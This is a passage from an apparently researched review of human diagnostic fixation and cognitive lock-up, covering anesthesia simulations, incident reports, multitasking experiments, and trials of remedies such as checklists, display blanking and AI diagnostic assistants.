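When asked afterwards for their leading diagnosis, eight of the 17 doctors given the neutral handover named bronchospasm, as did nine of the 17 who had been told about asthma. The examiners thought that doctors in both groups fixated on a single diagnosis. High airway pressure and falling oxygen seem to suggest bronchospasm strongly even without a hint from the handover, so the misleading cues may lie mostly in the symptoms. Making handovers more neutral would not remove those cues.

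At least eight doctors considered the right diagnosis but did not act on it. Across both groups, 21 considered a blocked tube, but only 13 took the tube out, the action that would have saved the patient. Taking out a tube that a patient depends on is alarming, and the researchers noted a general reluctance to do it. This resembles vagabonding more than fixation, although some doctors may also have judged the diagnosis too uncertain to justify the risk.

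An earlier Australian study suggests the opposite about early belief. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) reviewed 70 simulated ward emergencies handled by 25 doctors in their first year after medical school. The cases included internal bleeding after bowel surgery and an opioid overdose caused by a prescribing error. Two specialists watched the recordings and rated each doctor for several kinds of error, including anchoring, defined as fixating early on one feature at the expense of understanding the whole situation. An error counted only if both specialists saw it.

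Anchoring occurred in 53 of the 70 sessions and was associated with slower diagnosis. The published estimate of the delay, 0.2, lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.0, so at least one of these figures must be wrong and the size of the delay is unknown.

Even if the estimate had been printed correctly, the direction of cause would be unclear because the raters could see how well each session had gone, as with the teamwork ratings at Halden. The study also linked anchoring to premature closure, or accepting a diagnosis too early. But one of the two questions used to rate premature closure asked whether the doctor tended to "anchor on to" an early feature, so the two measures were bound to overlap somewhat.

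The high rate of anchoring also suggests that the raters were counting something milder than fixation. Doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, which must have included at least 40 of the 53 with anchoring. In most sessions with anchoring, then, the doctor concentrated on one feature early and still got the right answer, much as the adaptive doctor does in the model. The behavior the raters counted did not clearly become less common over the year, although the doctors' leadership and communication improved.

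Neither study shows how much an early belief delays diagnosis. Random allocation is the better way to find out, since it prevents slower doctors from ending up mostly in one group. A repeat of the South African trial would need many more participants and a patient who deteriorates more slowly, so that most doctors reach the diagnosis before the simulation ends.

### Real patients, on video and in reports

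Yan Xiao and Colin Mackenzie studied anesthesia in real trauma care. Their wider project included videos of teams treating injured patients. A progress report on the project from the University of Maryland at Baltimore, *Development and Enhancement of a Model of Performance and Decision Making*, describes combining some of the videos with recordings of the anesthesia staff's own heart rhythm and blood pressure. Morrison and his co-authors cite Xiao and Mackenzie's 1995 paper on fixation among the evidence that belief makes people less open to contrary cues.

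Video of real care is valuable because people remember and record their own mistakes badly. *Comparison of self-reporting of deficiencies in airway management with video analyses* (Mackenzie, Jefferies and colleagues, 1996) compared videos with three kinds of self-report, including the record staff keep during treatment and a quality assurance report they complete later. *The performance and assessment of hospital trauma teams* reports that, in trauma care more broadly, reviewers relying on medical notes missed 80% of the resuscitation errors that video revealed. Notes are also unlikely to show how often a doctor returned to the same diagnosis, such as considering asthma ten times.

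The same review reports that researchers who examined cases on video found mistakes of process and reasoning in every one, but seldom judged that the mistakes had harmed the patient. So, as with plan continuation in cockpits, finding faulty reasoning in a fatal case is weak evidence that it caused the death.

Video is less good at showing what people believe. Rudolph could ask her residents about the recording afterwards, and she knew from the start what was wrong with the patient. In real trauma care, even the reviewers may not know what is wrong, and the team has no reason to think aloud. *Observational videos can identify ways to improve emergency endotracheal intubation*, a summary of later work by Mackenzie, Xiao and others, lists poor sound and events outside the camera's view among the limitations. Poor sound makes fixation particularly hard to study, because people often voice a change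 of diagnosis before they visibly act on it.

Incident reports cover many more hospitals but contain much less detail. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applied a common three-level scheme to reports that staff had sent anonymously to a German database in 2013. The reviewers found failures to perceive information in 38.0% of the reports, failures to understand it in 31.5%, and failures to foresee what would happen next in 12.0%. They identified no such error in the remaining 18.5%.

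The 31.5% is not a rate of fixation, because the category includes errors that need not involve persisting against contrary evidence. In one, a nurse prepared a drug at its usual strength when the order called for a different one. In another, staff did not know how an unfamiliar pump worked. Other categories may also include fixation, because the reviewers counted only the most basic error when several were connected. An anesthetist who was so sure of asthma that she never looked at another monitor would be counted under perception, even though her belief kept her from looking.

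The boundary between the levels was also hard to draw. The two reviewers initially agreed on whether there was an error in 90% of cases, but on its level in only 66.9%. Cohen's kappa for the level was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reports are also selective. Staff choose whether to submit them, and tend not to report events such as severe complications that might lead to a lawsuit. Some hospitals do not allow publication, and editors remove details that could identify anyone.

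A similar classification of 143 aviation incidents put 76.3% of the errors under perception and 20.3% under understanding. The German researchers suggest that training and experience may explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation they give is that pilots always have the same instruments in front of them, while an anesthetist must seek information and decide which extra monitoring is worth the risk. This fits the model's assumption that cues come from action. But different people classified the two sets of incidents, and with agreement this modest, some of the gap may come from how they applied the categories.

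One of the German reports describes a case much like Logsdail's. An anesthetist placed a breathing tube after seeing the entrance to the windpipe, but the monitor then showed no exhaled carbon dioxide. The anesthetist assumed that the airways were blocked and tried to force air in. This produced small oscillations in the carbon dioxide trace, which could have been mistaken for a sign that the tube was in the right place. The senior doctor who came to help looked through a bronchoscope, a thin viewing instrument, and found the tube in the gullet. The patient's oxygen had dropped by then, but the team replaced the tube without further problems. The reviewers presented the case as an example of recovering an accurate view of the situation. The report does not show whether the anesthetist already doubted the first diagnosis when the senior doctor arrived, or would have kept trying to force air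 in.

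## Laboratory experiments on handling several faults at once

The patients in the simulated anesthesia studies mostly had a single problem. In experiments on cognitive lock-up, participants supervise several simulated subsystems, and a second fault appears while they are diagnosing the first. The experimenter records when they notice the second fault and when they act on it. A participant who notices it late has probably stopped monitoring, while one who notices promptly but acts late has more likely decided to leave it until later.

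To detect lock-up, an experiment must introduce the second fault before the participant can finish with the first. Otherwise, handling faults one at a time does no harm, and researchers cannot distinguish lock-up from orderly work.

### Four subsystems and a second fault

Moray and Rotenberg's 1989 experiment used a simulated heat-transfer plant with four subsystems. Mioch and colleagues describe two of its scenarios, one with a single fault and one in which a second fault occurred in a different subsystem before participants could have dealt with the first. Moray and Rotenberg studied eye movements as well as control actions, and found that participants took much longer to turn their attention to the second fault than to the first. They attributed the delay to people's limited capacity to process information. The delay fits that explanation, but it could also have occurred because participants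 had decided to finish dealing with the first fault before looking elsewhere.

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making in ship operation* (Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel, 1994), 24 second-year students at a maritime institute supervised a ship's navigation, propulsion, electricity and cargo. When a subsystem deviated from its normal range, the student had to request information and diagnose the cause before correcting it. The students concentrated on the diagnosis and neglected to monitor the other subsystems.

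Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues published what appears to be the same experiment in 1996 under the title *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*. When another subsystem developed a fault, participants could stabilize it to gain more time for diagnosis. They tended not to interrupt the diagnosis they had begun, though their strategies and reasoning ability varied greatly. Mioch and colleagues report that most participants never used the option to stabilize.

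Stabilizing first and diagnosing later protected the heart-surgery patient whose blood pressure collapsed. Reluctance to switch is only one possible reason the students passed up the chance to do this. They may instead have failed to notice the new fault or not understood how it would develop.

In the first experiment of *Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000), 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked the subsystems and made them take longer to solve problems. The students again tended to handle disturbances one after another, which Kerstholt and Passenier called tunnel vision. This was one reason the students coped poorly when a fault spread. A second experiment tested support tools.

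### When it is sensible to finish first

Some of this behavior may have been reasonable, because an operator who leaves a diagnosis half-finished loses time. Suppose the first fault does harm at a rate of h₁ per second until someone fixes it, and the second at a rate of h₂. The first needs another r seconds of work, and the second needs t. Each switch between faults takes s seconds, while the operator works out the current situation.

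An operator who finishes the first fault delays the second by r seconds. An operator who switches at once delays the first by t + 2s seconds, because he or she has to fix the second fault and move twice. Switching therefore does less harm only if:

h₂ × r > h₁ × (t + 2s)

In an invented example, t is 20 seconds and s is 5. With 60 seconds of work left on the first fault, the operator should switch if the second fault is more than half as harmful as the first. With 10 seconds left, the second fault must be more than three times as harmful to justify switching, or more than six times if half of all second alarms are false. An operator who finishes a nearly complete repair before switching, or who responds slowly to an unreliable alarm, may therefore be making the right choice.

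The formula applies only if harm builds up steadily. It does not cover faults that become irreversible at a fixed moment, such as when an aircraft reaches the ground.

### Attention, invested effort or the cost of switching

There are three competing explanations of lock-up. Moray and Rotenberg's is that attention is limited, and the first fault takes up so much of it that people do not notice the second or cannot think about it. Another is that people are reluctant to waste the effort they have already put in. The third is that they may be responding, more or less sensibly, to the time and effort that switching takes.

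In *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Amsterdam, Meij (2004) tried to decide between explanations like these. Participants fought simulated fires on a ship. They had to detect each fire, diagnose it and choose the right treatment, and a second fire could break out while they were dealing with the first.

According to Mioch and colleagues, participants detected the second fire but did not tend to it until they had put out the first, so a failure to notice can't explain the delay. Meij also made the first fire harder to diagnose, which should have worsened lock-up if people were short of mental capacity. Schreuder and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, report that the harder diagnosis made no difference to the degree of lock-up. Mioch and colleagues describe the same result more narrowly, as no difference in when participants detected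 the second fire. If only detection was unaffected, the harder diagnosis could still have made people slower to act on a fire they had seen.

The effect of invested effort depended on how much of the task remained. Schreuder and Mioch report that participants who had invested a lot were more likely to stay with the first fire if they had nearly finished, but more likely to abandon it if they still had a lot to do. People who simply hated to waste effort would have stayed in both cases. Mioch and colleagues, in a shorter summary, report instead that lock-up became more likely when the first task needed more time to complete. Schreuder and Mioch's version is more credible because they also found more lock-up near completion in their own experiment.

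Meij found much less lock-up when the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks, so people do take the drawbacks into account. But some lock-up remained, and the drawbacks had to be disproportionately small before participants would leave the first fire. Meij concluded that participants noticed they had a choice but were biased against switching. Neither account of his experiments gives the size of these effects, so it is unclear how much of the lock-up was a reasonable response to the drawbacks of switching.

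### The nearly extinguished fire

Schreuder and Mioch used Meij's fire-fighting task to separate the effects of time pressure and how close a task was to completion. Their 46 participants included 20 university students, 15 employees or trainees of TNO, the Dutch applied research organization, and six current or former members of a Rotterdam hockey club. After 15 minutes of training, each participant went through 25 scenarios, eight of which counted. The highest scorer won 20 euros.

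To diagnose an ordinary fire, a participant asked up to four yes-or-no questions, and the screen locked for four seconds after each. In the eight scenarios that counted, an urgent fire with its own symbol broke out after the first or third question. Participants earned one point for putting out an ordinary fire and three for an urgent one, and lost the same number if the fire burned down. They could see how long they had for the first fire but not for the urgent one, which always burned down if they finished dealing with the first fire before turning to it.

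Participants finished dealing with the first fire before switching to the urgent one in 11% of scenarios when the urgent fire appeared after one question, and in 43% when it appeared after three. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 43 percentage points for the difference and a large standardized effect of about 0.9. Participants also took longer to switch when the first fire was nearly out (5.9 seconds compared with 4.1). That difference has a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.7 seconds and a standardized effect of about 0.6.

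Participants had responded to the first fire in 1.1 seconds, but this is a poor baseline for the other response times because anyone who pressed a question button just before noticing the urgent fire could do nothing for four seconds, even if they wanted to switch.

Schreuder and Mioch summarize earlier studies of investment decisions in which people similarly tended to complete a project even when it was economically unwise. The tendency was stronger when the project was 90% complete than when it was 10% or 50% complete.

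The result does not by itself show a bias, since a participant with one question left faced only four more seconds of locked screen, and one with three left faced 12. Participants did not know that the urgent fire would burn down in the meantime, and might reasonably have thought a short delay safer than a long one. The scoring provides a better test. For a first fire that was nearly out, the possible scores were:

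| Time allowed for the first fire | Switch at once | Finish first, lose the urgent fire | Finish first, save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 25 seconds | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The outcome in the last column could never happen, but participants did not know that. With 55 seconds, they had time to put out the urgent fire and return to the first, so finishing the first fire before switching could never score more than switching immediately. With 25 seconds, switching meant losing the first fire. If p is the chance of still saving the urgent fire after finishing the first, finishing the first is worth 6p − 2 points on average, which is more than the two points for switching when p is above two thirds. Participants who were weighing gains and losses should therefore have finished the first fire more often under the 25-second deadline.

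Schreuder and Mioch found no significant effect of the deadline. This counts against the idea that participants were carefully calculating whether to switch, and supports Meij's view that being close to finishing a task in itself makes people want to continue. However, some participants may have worried about forgetting the three answers they already had, which would be a good reason not to switch.

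Participants met every test condition twice, and with practice they finished the first fire before the urgent one less often, in 21% of scenarios the second time compared with 34% the first. Nearness to completion still had a significant effect the second time, but participants saw their total score only at the end, so they had limited feedback on how their choices affected it.

### Conflicting results on time pressure

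Mioch and colleagues had expected time pressure to make lock-up more likely. In their computer model of a pilot, each goal has a priority that rises while the goal waits. The simulated pilot switches goals only when another goal's priority exceeds the current goal's by more than a switching threshold. This threshold rises once the work needed takes up more than about 75% of the time available.

In Schreuder and Mioch's experiment, the figure was at least 88% under the tight deadline and at most 40% under the loose one, yet they found no difference in lock-up. They had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. They argue that the null result is more convincing because the incentive to finish first under the tight deadline should have increased lock-up. But if time pressure by itself made people more willing to switch, it could have canceled out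 the effect of the incentive.

A 2006 experiment by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman, in which participants handled simultaneous emergencies on a ship, makes this possibility more plausible. Schreuder and Mioch report that overloaded participants did not know what to do and switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required. These participants showed no lock-up, and their behavior resembles vagabonding, except that they jumped between tasks rather than diagnoses.

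Two studies with pilots suggest the opposite. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) measured how long 16 pilots in a high-fidelity flight simulator took to start a new, high-priority task. Its results suggest that time pressure and having more tasks made lock-up more likely. Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues (2011), in *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person*, had pilots fly two approaches in which an autopilot failed and the runway then changed. When both events came later, leaving less time to prepare, the pilots strayed further from the specified route.

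Jipp and her colleagues interpreted this as lock-up, but a pilot who is short of time may fly less accurately and still switch between tasks without difficulty. The 16-pilot study is better evidence because it measured the delay directly. It also combined time pressure with more tasks, whereas Schreuder and Mioch only shortened the deadline for the first fire, so both results may be right. A deadline on the current task gives people a reason to finish it, and having many other tasks may make switching harder.

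### Working memory and sustained attention

Individuals differed in nearly all of these experiments. Jipp, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, investigated why in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016). Eighty-five participants monitored automated aircraft functions, and some failures were followed by another. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* (2016), the participants were students aged 18 to 39 who watched displays like those of an Airbus A320, where the autopilot failed and then an engine failed. Jipp also tested their sustained attention and their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

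Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both, with a small advantage on the first failure and a larger one on the second.

Jipp's result is the strongest evidence that limited attention contributes to lock-up. Meij found that a harder diagnosis made no difference, but the two findings may not conflict, because Meij varied the task and Jipp compared people. A good working memory may also help by making it easier to put the first task aside and pick it up again. Jipp did not assign people their abilities, so part of the advantage could come from something correlated with those abilities, such as experience of fast computer tasks.

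The abstract does not quantify these differences. With a sample of 85, an observed correlation of 0.3, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.48. A correlation that uncertain would be a weak basis for choosing operators by test score, though Jipp recommends considering selection as a remedy.

Attention also varies from moment to moment in the same person. Lewis and Gutzwiller (2023), in *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*, gave people several computer tasks to do at once. After participants failed at one task, the researchers presented it again alongside a competing task. Participants did worse on the competing task than after a success, and the effect faded as the delay after the failure grew. A recent error therefore seems to hold people's attention briefly. This could add to lock-up when an operator's first attempt at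 a repair fails, but it is too brief to explain a lapse lasting minutes.

Together, the experiments suggest that cognitive lock-up has more than one cause. Limited attention helps explain why people stop monitoring and why some are slower than others, but not why Meij's participants left unattended a fire they had seen. Switching tasks takes time and effort, which explains part of their reluctance. The rest looks like an excessive preference for finishing the current task, which depends more on how little work is left than on how much effort they have already put in.

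### Replications, students and artificial tasks

Several experiments have found that people handle faults one after another. Schreuder and Mioch reproduced Meij's finding on nearness to completion, but with the same kind of task. Most of this work comes from a small group of connected Dutch researchers. Kerstholt helped supervise Meij's dissertation, and Mioch worked on both the computer model and the fire-fighting experiment. There seems to be no direct replication of Jipp's finding on working memory.

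Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reviewed the literature up to 2024 and relied heavily on the same few studies. The review states in one place that Schreuder and Mioch found a significant increase in lock-up under time pressure, and in two others, correctly, that they found no such effect. It also describes a pilot who keeps watching a thunderstorm after an engine fails. That pilot was a computer model whose designers had built in a switching cost, so the delay illustrates their theory but is not further evidence for it.

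Schreuder and Mioch's participants had only 15 minutes of training, and their lock-up fell by more than a third between the first and second attempts. Professionals have far more practice, but perhaps not with two serious failures at once. Kerstholt's participants knew more about their subject, but they were still maritime students. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* notes that lock-up is rarely observable, even though the fire-fighting experiment produced it in 43% of scenarios in one condition. The task was designed to provoke lock-up, so its figures are weak evidence of how often operators lock up at work.

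Schreuder and Mioch argue that their result should apply to other fields because fire-fighting in the game is a well-defined problem, and people solve such problems with general-purpose methods. That argument supports extending the result to other well-defined problems, but real faults are often poorly defined. The game also marked the urgent fire with a special symbol, whereas the crew of Eastern 401 had to work out for themselves that the altitude mattered more than the light. Telling people which task is urgent should make switching easier, so the game may understate the difficulty of switching. It may also overstate it, because a pilot who could lose the aircraft has a stronger reason to switch than a player who could lose three points.

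### Why switching tasks differs from revising a diagnosis

None of these results shows that people are slow to revise a wrong diagnosis. In the fire-fighting game, the answers to the questions were always true and led through a printed chart to the right treatment. Participants who finished the first fire too early had correctly identified the type of fire. No evidence contradicted their diagnosis, so they could not have been fixated.

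Persistence can have opposite effects in the two situations. In Morrison et al.'s model of anesthesia, finishing a treatment can produce the evidence needed to revise the diagnosis. When a second, more urgent fault is waiting, finishing the first only delays work on the second. Training people to break off sooner might therefore reduce lock-up but also leave more of their diagnoses untested.

The same people may be prone to both lock-up and fixation, since poor working memory could make it harder to switch tasks and to keep track of contrary evidence. Singh calls for controlled studies to distinguish lock-up from fixation of attention. An experimenter could give the first fault misleading early symptoms, followed by evidence of its true cause, and introduce a more urgent fault elsewhere in half the runs. The experimenter could then measure separately how long participants took to change their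 diagnosis and to switch tasks, and see whether those who were slow at one were also slow at the other.

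## Trials of ways to prevent or break fixation

Remedies for fixation change the people involved, the procedures they follow, the displays and tools they use, or their training. Very few researchers have tested whether any remedy makes people give up a wrong diagnosis while a fault is still developing. Most trials measure a related outcome, such as whether a team completes the right treatment steps or a pilot abandons a dangerous landing.

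### Another person's view

A fresh observer has an advantage because they have not been interpreting every new sign in light of the first diagnosis. Woods and colleagues describe several ways to give a team this advantage: bringing in someone with a different background, having some members assess the situation separately, and assigning a devil's advocate to criticize the group's assessment. They suggest that these techniques may work in principle but do not present them as proven.

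The evidence that fresh observers help break fixation is almost entirely observational. Only outsiders caught the wrong diagnoses in Woods's simulator runs, and a consultant answering the cardiac arrest call put Logsdail's breathing tube in the right place. But newcomers tend to arrive late, when the evidence is strongest and the first treatment has plainly failed, so the original team might have changed its mind anyway. Newcomers who accept the team's explanation are also easy to overlook afterwards, because nothing changes when they arrive.

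A simulator experiment could deal with both problems. The experimenter would send a newcomer to a random half of the crews at a fixed moment, and compare how many crews in each half then revised their diagnosis. Half of the newcomers could hear the crew's diagnosis on arrival, as in a normal handover, while the others looked at the instruments before hearing it. If hearing the diagnosis first removed most of the benefit, hospitals and control rooms would need to change how they brief people who come to help.

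There is even less evidence for assigning a critic. The role might have helped in Logsdail's case, where a colleague asked whether the tube was in the right place but did not follow up. Someone assigned to challenge the diagnosis would have had a reason to insist. But colleagues may discount objections from a person who has to object. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, recommend a milder version, in which intensive care teams routinely ask "What are we missing?" They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the direct link between team culture and better reasoning.

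### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear crews generally had to diagnose an accident before choosing an emergency procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. Afterward, the industry introduced procedures that link actions to symptoms. Operators monitor a few conditions that keep the fuel safe, such as coolant staying well below its boiling point, and act when one of them fails, whatever the cause.

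The accident shows why this should help. A rule to keep injecting water until the coolant was safely below boiling would have kept the pumps running. According to the President's Commission, that would have saved the core even if the crew had still believed the valve was shut.

Such procedures make fixation less dangerous but don't make it less common, and they work only if the symptoms are visible. The Halden crews had a rule of this kind for a loss of feedwater, but false level readings kept most of them from starting emergency cooling in time. Some faults still require a diagnosis. For example, a crew must know which steam generator is leaking before closing it off. The Halden study is not a trial of symptom-based procedures, because none of its crews used the older kind.

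### Crisis checklists

Checklists in anesthesia usually start from a diagnosis and list what to do about it. St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid*, tested one with 20 teams at a German hospital. In their simulation, a healthy woman had a heart attack during a cesarean section. The researchers made the signs as clear as they could, with severe pain spreading to her neck, shoulder and left arm, and a change in the heart tracing typical of a major heart attack. Ten teams worked from memory, and the other ten could consult an electronic aid covering 36 emergencies.

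The teams with the aid completed 87.5% of 15 treatment steps, compared with 59% for the teams without it. Six of the eight teams analyzed in the aid group considered whether the patient's spinal anesthetic made a blood thinner risky, but no team without the aid did.

These figures leave out two teams that had the aid. Both decided that amniotic fluid had entered the woman's bloodstream, a rare complication of childbirth. They seized on her breathlessness and low oxygen, and kept the diagnosis even when the heart tracing and high blood pressure contradicted it. On the video, they kept looking for information that supported it. This meets both criteria for fixation. The researchers excluded the two teams because the study was about treatment, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the aid would want to count them. If the two teams are counted as completing none of the 15 steps, the aid group's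 score falls from 87.5% to 70%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some steps, such as calling for help, suit either diagnosis.

The aid probably did not cause the two wrong diagnoses. If the two errors had been spread at random among the 20 teams, there was a 24% chance that both would occur in the aid group. But the aid was also unlikely to prevent them, because the researchers had told participants to use it after making a diagnosis, so a fixated team would have opened the page for the wrong diagnosis. A checklist that started from a sign, such as low oxygen, could instead list the causes to rule out.

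The same two teams, which had the wrong diagnosis, are also evidence against relying on fresh observers. A consultant (a senior doctor) waited in a separate room until the anesthetist called for help. Only two other teams never called, and both were in the group without the aid. So a consultant apparently joined each team with the wrong diagnosis after the emergency had begun, and did not correct it.

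Another weakness of the trial is that practice may explain some of the advantage of the teams that used the aid for the heart attack. The researchers randomized the order of the two scenarios, but every team worked from memory in its first and with the aid in its second, so these teams had just practiced on another simulated crisis. However, their own accounts afterwards suggest that without the aid they would have done about as well as the teams that worked from memory.

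Even a good checklist helps only if people use it. St.Pierre and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80% of anesthetists said they would use such aids if they had them, but as few as 7% used the ones available.

### Taking the display away

Alarms add information, which is little use to someone too absorbed to notice it. In *GHOST* (2003), Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron instead tried removing the instrument a pilot was concentrating on. They had seen the problem in an earlier simulation, where one pilot was convinced that a certain waypoint was the refueling area, although the cockpit map showed otherwise. When his fuel did not increase, he assumed he had missed the waypoint and kept flying back to it until the tank was empty.

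In the main experiment, pilots flew a simulator to an airfield near Toulouse where fog made landing dangerous. The right decision was to return to the airport they had left. None of the seven pilots who flew without help turned back. Four crashed, and three landed by luck through a gap in the fog. For another 12 pilots, an experimenter at a second computer blanked the navigation display for a few seconds, put short warnings in its place, and then sent a message to the central display telling them to fly back. Nine of these 12 pilots turned back.

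The large difference between the groups may not be due to the intervention, because they behaved differently before any display went blank. All 12 pilots in the second group circled the airfield at least twice before the experimenter stepped in, whereas five of the seven unaided pilots in the first group had crashed or landed after one circuit. The second group may have been more cautious from the start, or pilots who finished quickly may have ended up in the first group because there was no time to intervene. The other two unaided pilots flew more than one circuit and both crashed, but two pilots are too few for a fair comparison.

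The pilots who got help received an instruction as well as a blank screen, and the wording of the instruction mattered. Pilots ignored "Don't land", which they took for a simulator fault, but obeyed "Fly back to Blagnac". Of the three pilots who carried on regardless, two said they were testing the simulator. The third had circled five times before the display went blank, and said he never noticed it go blank.

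A later experiment was better designed. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) randomly assigned French defense staff to two groups and had them inspect a target through a ground robot's camera. During the inspection, the robot's battery ran low and it began to drive itself home. The screen showed this in three places, and participants had learned beforehand to let the robot go. Eight of the 12 in the control group kept trying to inspect the target, and all eight said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery.

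For the 11 people in the other group, the camera picture vanished for one second, and then an explanation appeared in its place. All 11 noticed the battery failure, and ten let the robot go. If the intervention had no effect, a gap this large in its favor would occur by chance in about one in 144 experiments.

Eye tracking showed that nine of the 11 looked elsewhere while the picture was blank, in the second before the explanation appeared, five of them at the battery gauge. Removing the picture therefore seems to free a person's attention. It is unknown whether removing it changes decisions without the explanation, because no group had one without the other.

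This is good evidence for a remedy against cognitive lock-up. The control participants missed the battery warning rather than misreading it. Someone with a wrong diagnosis, by contrast, may look at the right gauge and explain it away. The method also requires a system that has already identified what the person is missing, and in a garden-path problem the same misleading data may cause the system to err too. Dehais and colleagues regard the method as a last resort for very dangerous situations, because removing information even briefly can be hazardous.

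### Tools that give advice

The design of a support tool can affect whether its user examines the evidence. In the second experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier had 30 maritime students diagnose disturbances on a simulated ship with one of two tools. One gave the correct action directly, and the other gave it only after the student had entered the values of the symptoms.

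Students whose tool simply gave the answer took more wrong actions than students who had to look up and enter symptoms. Looking up each symptom probably made the second group check that the advice fitted the problem. When the researchers took the tools away, the two groups performed equally well, though the second group worked in a more structured way. The published summary does not give the size of the difference in wrong actions. The experiment measured actions, so it does not show that either tool helped anyone revise a diagnosis.

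Some recent trials of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine come closer to measuring revision, because physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. In a randomized trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, 43 of the 70 physicians worked this way. After they answered alone, a version of GPT-4 gave its own analysis and explained where it agreed and disagreed with them. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. On the questions about the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. A higher score could reflect a better choice of test rather than a new diagnosis, and some of the gain may have come from looking at the case twice.

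In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose 82 difficult hormone disorders from written case reports, then diagnose them again after seeing the output of an AI system called PULSE. The specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses.

The specialists were hardly fixated on their own first answers, although this result may at first suggest that they clung to most of their mistakes. PULSE's own leading diagnosis was right in only 47 of the 82 cases, and the published percentages imply that each specialist was still wrong in just four to ten of those 47. In the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, no specialist ended up right in more than three. Many of those cases were probably too hard for the specialists anyway, but they sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis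 for PULSE's wrong one. The greater danger was automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that physicians with AI help corrected 435 of 872 wrong first diagnoses and did not abandon any of 808 correct ones. That rate of zero is surprising compared with the results for PULSE. It may have occurred because the AI seldom contradicted a physician who was right.

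An AI that sees the physician's answer first may not be a fresh observer. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on that view anyway. The title of a later study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), describes the same problem. The obvious precaution is to have the AI finish its analysis before anyone shows it the physician's diagnosis.

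Offering more possibilities is not enough by itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received an AI's list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those who received no advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 9 points better. Similarly, Rudolph found that the anesthesia residents who considered the most diagnoses did not solve the problem.

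In the trials by Everett and Huang, physicians worked on written cases and had several minutes for each. The patients did not deteriorate, and no physician had begun a treatment that they would have to admit was wrong. The results show that physicians will often change a diagnosis when a credible source offers another one, but they do not show that physicians would do so during an emergency.

### Training

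Debiasing training teaches people about the habits of thought behind fixation and how to interrupt them. Réa-Neto and Vieira conclude that awareness of biases is not enough. They suggest that doctors pause at critical moments, such as a handover or an unexpected deterioration, and ask whether the diagnosis still explains what is happening and whether any new evidence contradicts it. No controlled trial has yet shown that such pauses improve diagnosis. The captain at Kegworth began a similar pause when he asked what indications the crew had actually had, but a radio call interrupted him.

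Practice in a simulator does not obviously help either. Among the first-year doctors whom Prakash and colleagues studied in simulated emergencies, anchoring did not clearly decline over the year. Most simulator training also has people practice handling equipment failures rather than their own mistakes, as Neelam Naikar and Alyson Saunders observed in the Australian military (in *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, ed. Johnson, 2002). For example, an instructor acting as navigator might deliberately select the wrong weapons mode to see whether the pilot noticed. If the pilot didn't, the instructor would point it out, and they would usually correct it before the attack. Naikar and Saunders would leave the error in place so that the pilot could learn to recognize its effects and recover. They call the first applications of this approach encouraging but give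 no trial results.

In the same volume, Machteld van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa ask whether fixation can be overcome once it has begun. They argue that training and better alarms aim to prevent fixation and do little for a pilot who is already fixated and rejecting advice. They also doubt the usual explanation, that complex situations overload people's limited mental capacity, because fixation occurs in simple situations too.

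Van der Vlugt and Wieringa, borrowing from the psychologist Paul Watzlawick, propose that anyone trying to break a fixation must first understand why the behavior makes sense to the fixated person. With Logsdail's anesthetist, that might have meant asking what made him sure of anaphylaxis, and what he would expect to see if the tube were in the wrong place. They did not test the idea, and they note that Watzlawick's methods take days or weeks, while an operator may have only minutes.

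### The cost of revising too readily

Any remedy that makes people quicker to drop a wrong diagnosis may also make them quicker to drop a right one. Morrison and his co-authors warned that, at worst, people end up vagabonding, which means jumping from one diagnosis to another without settling on any.

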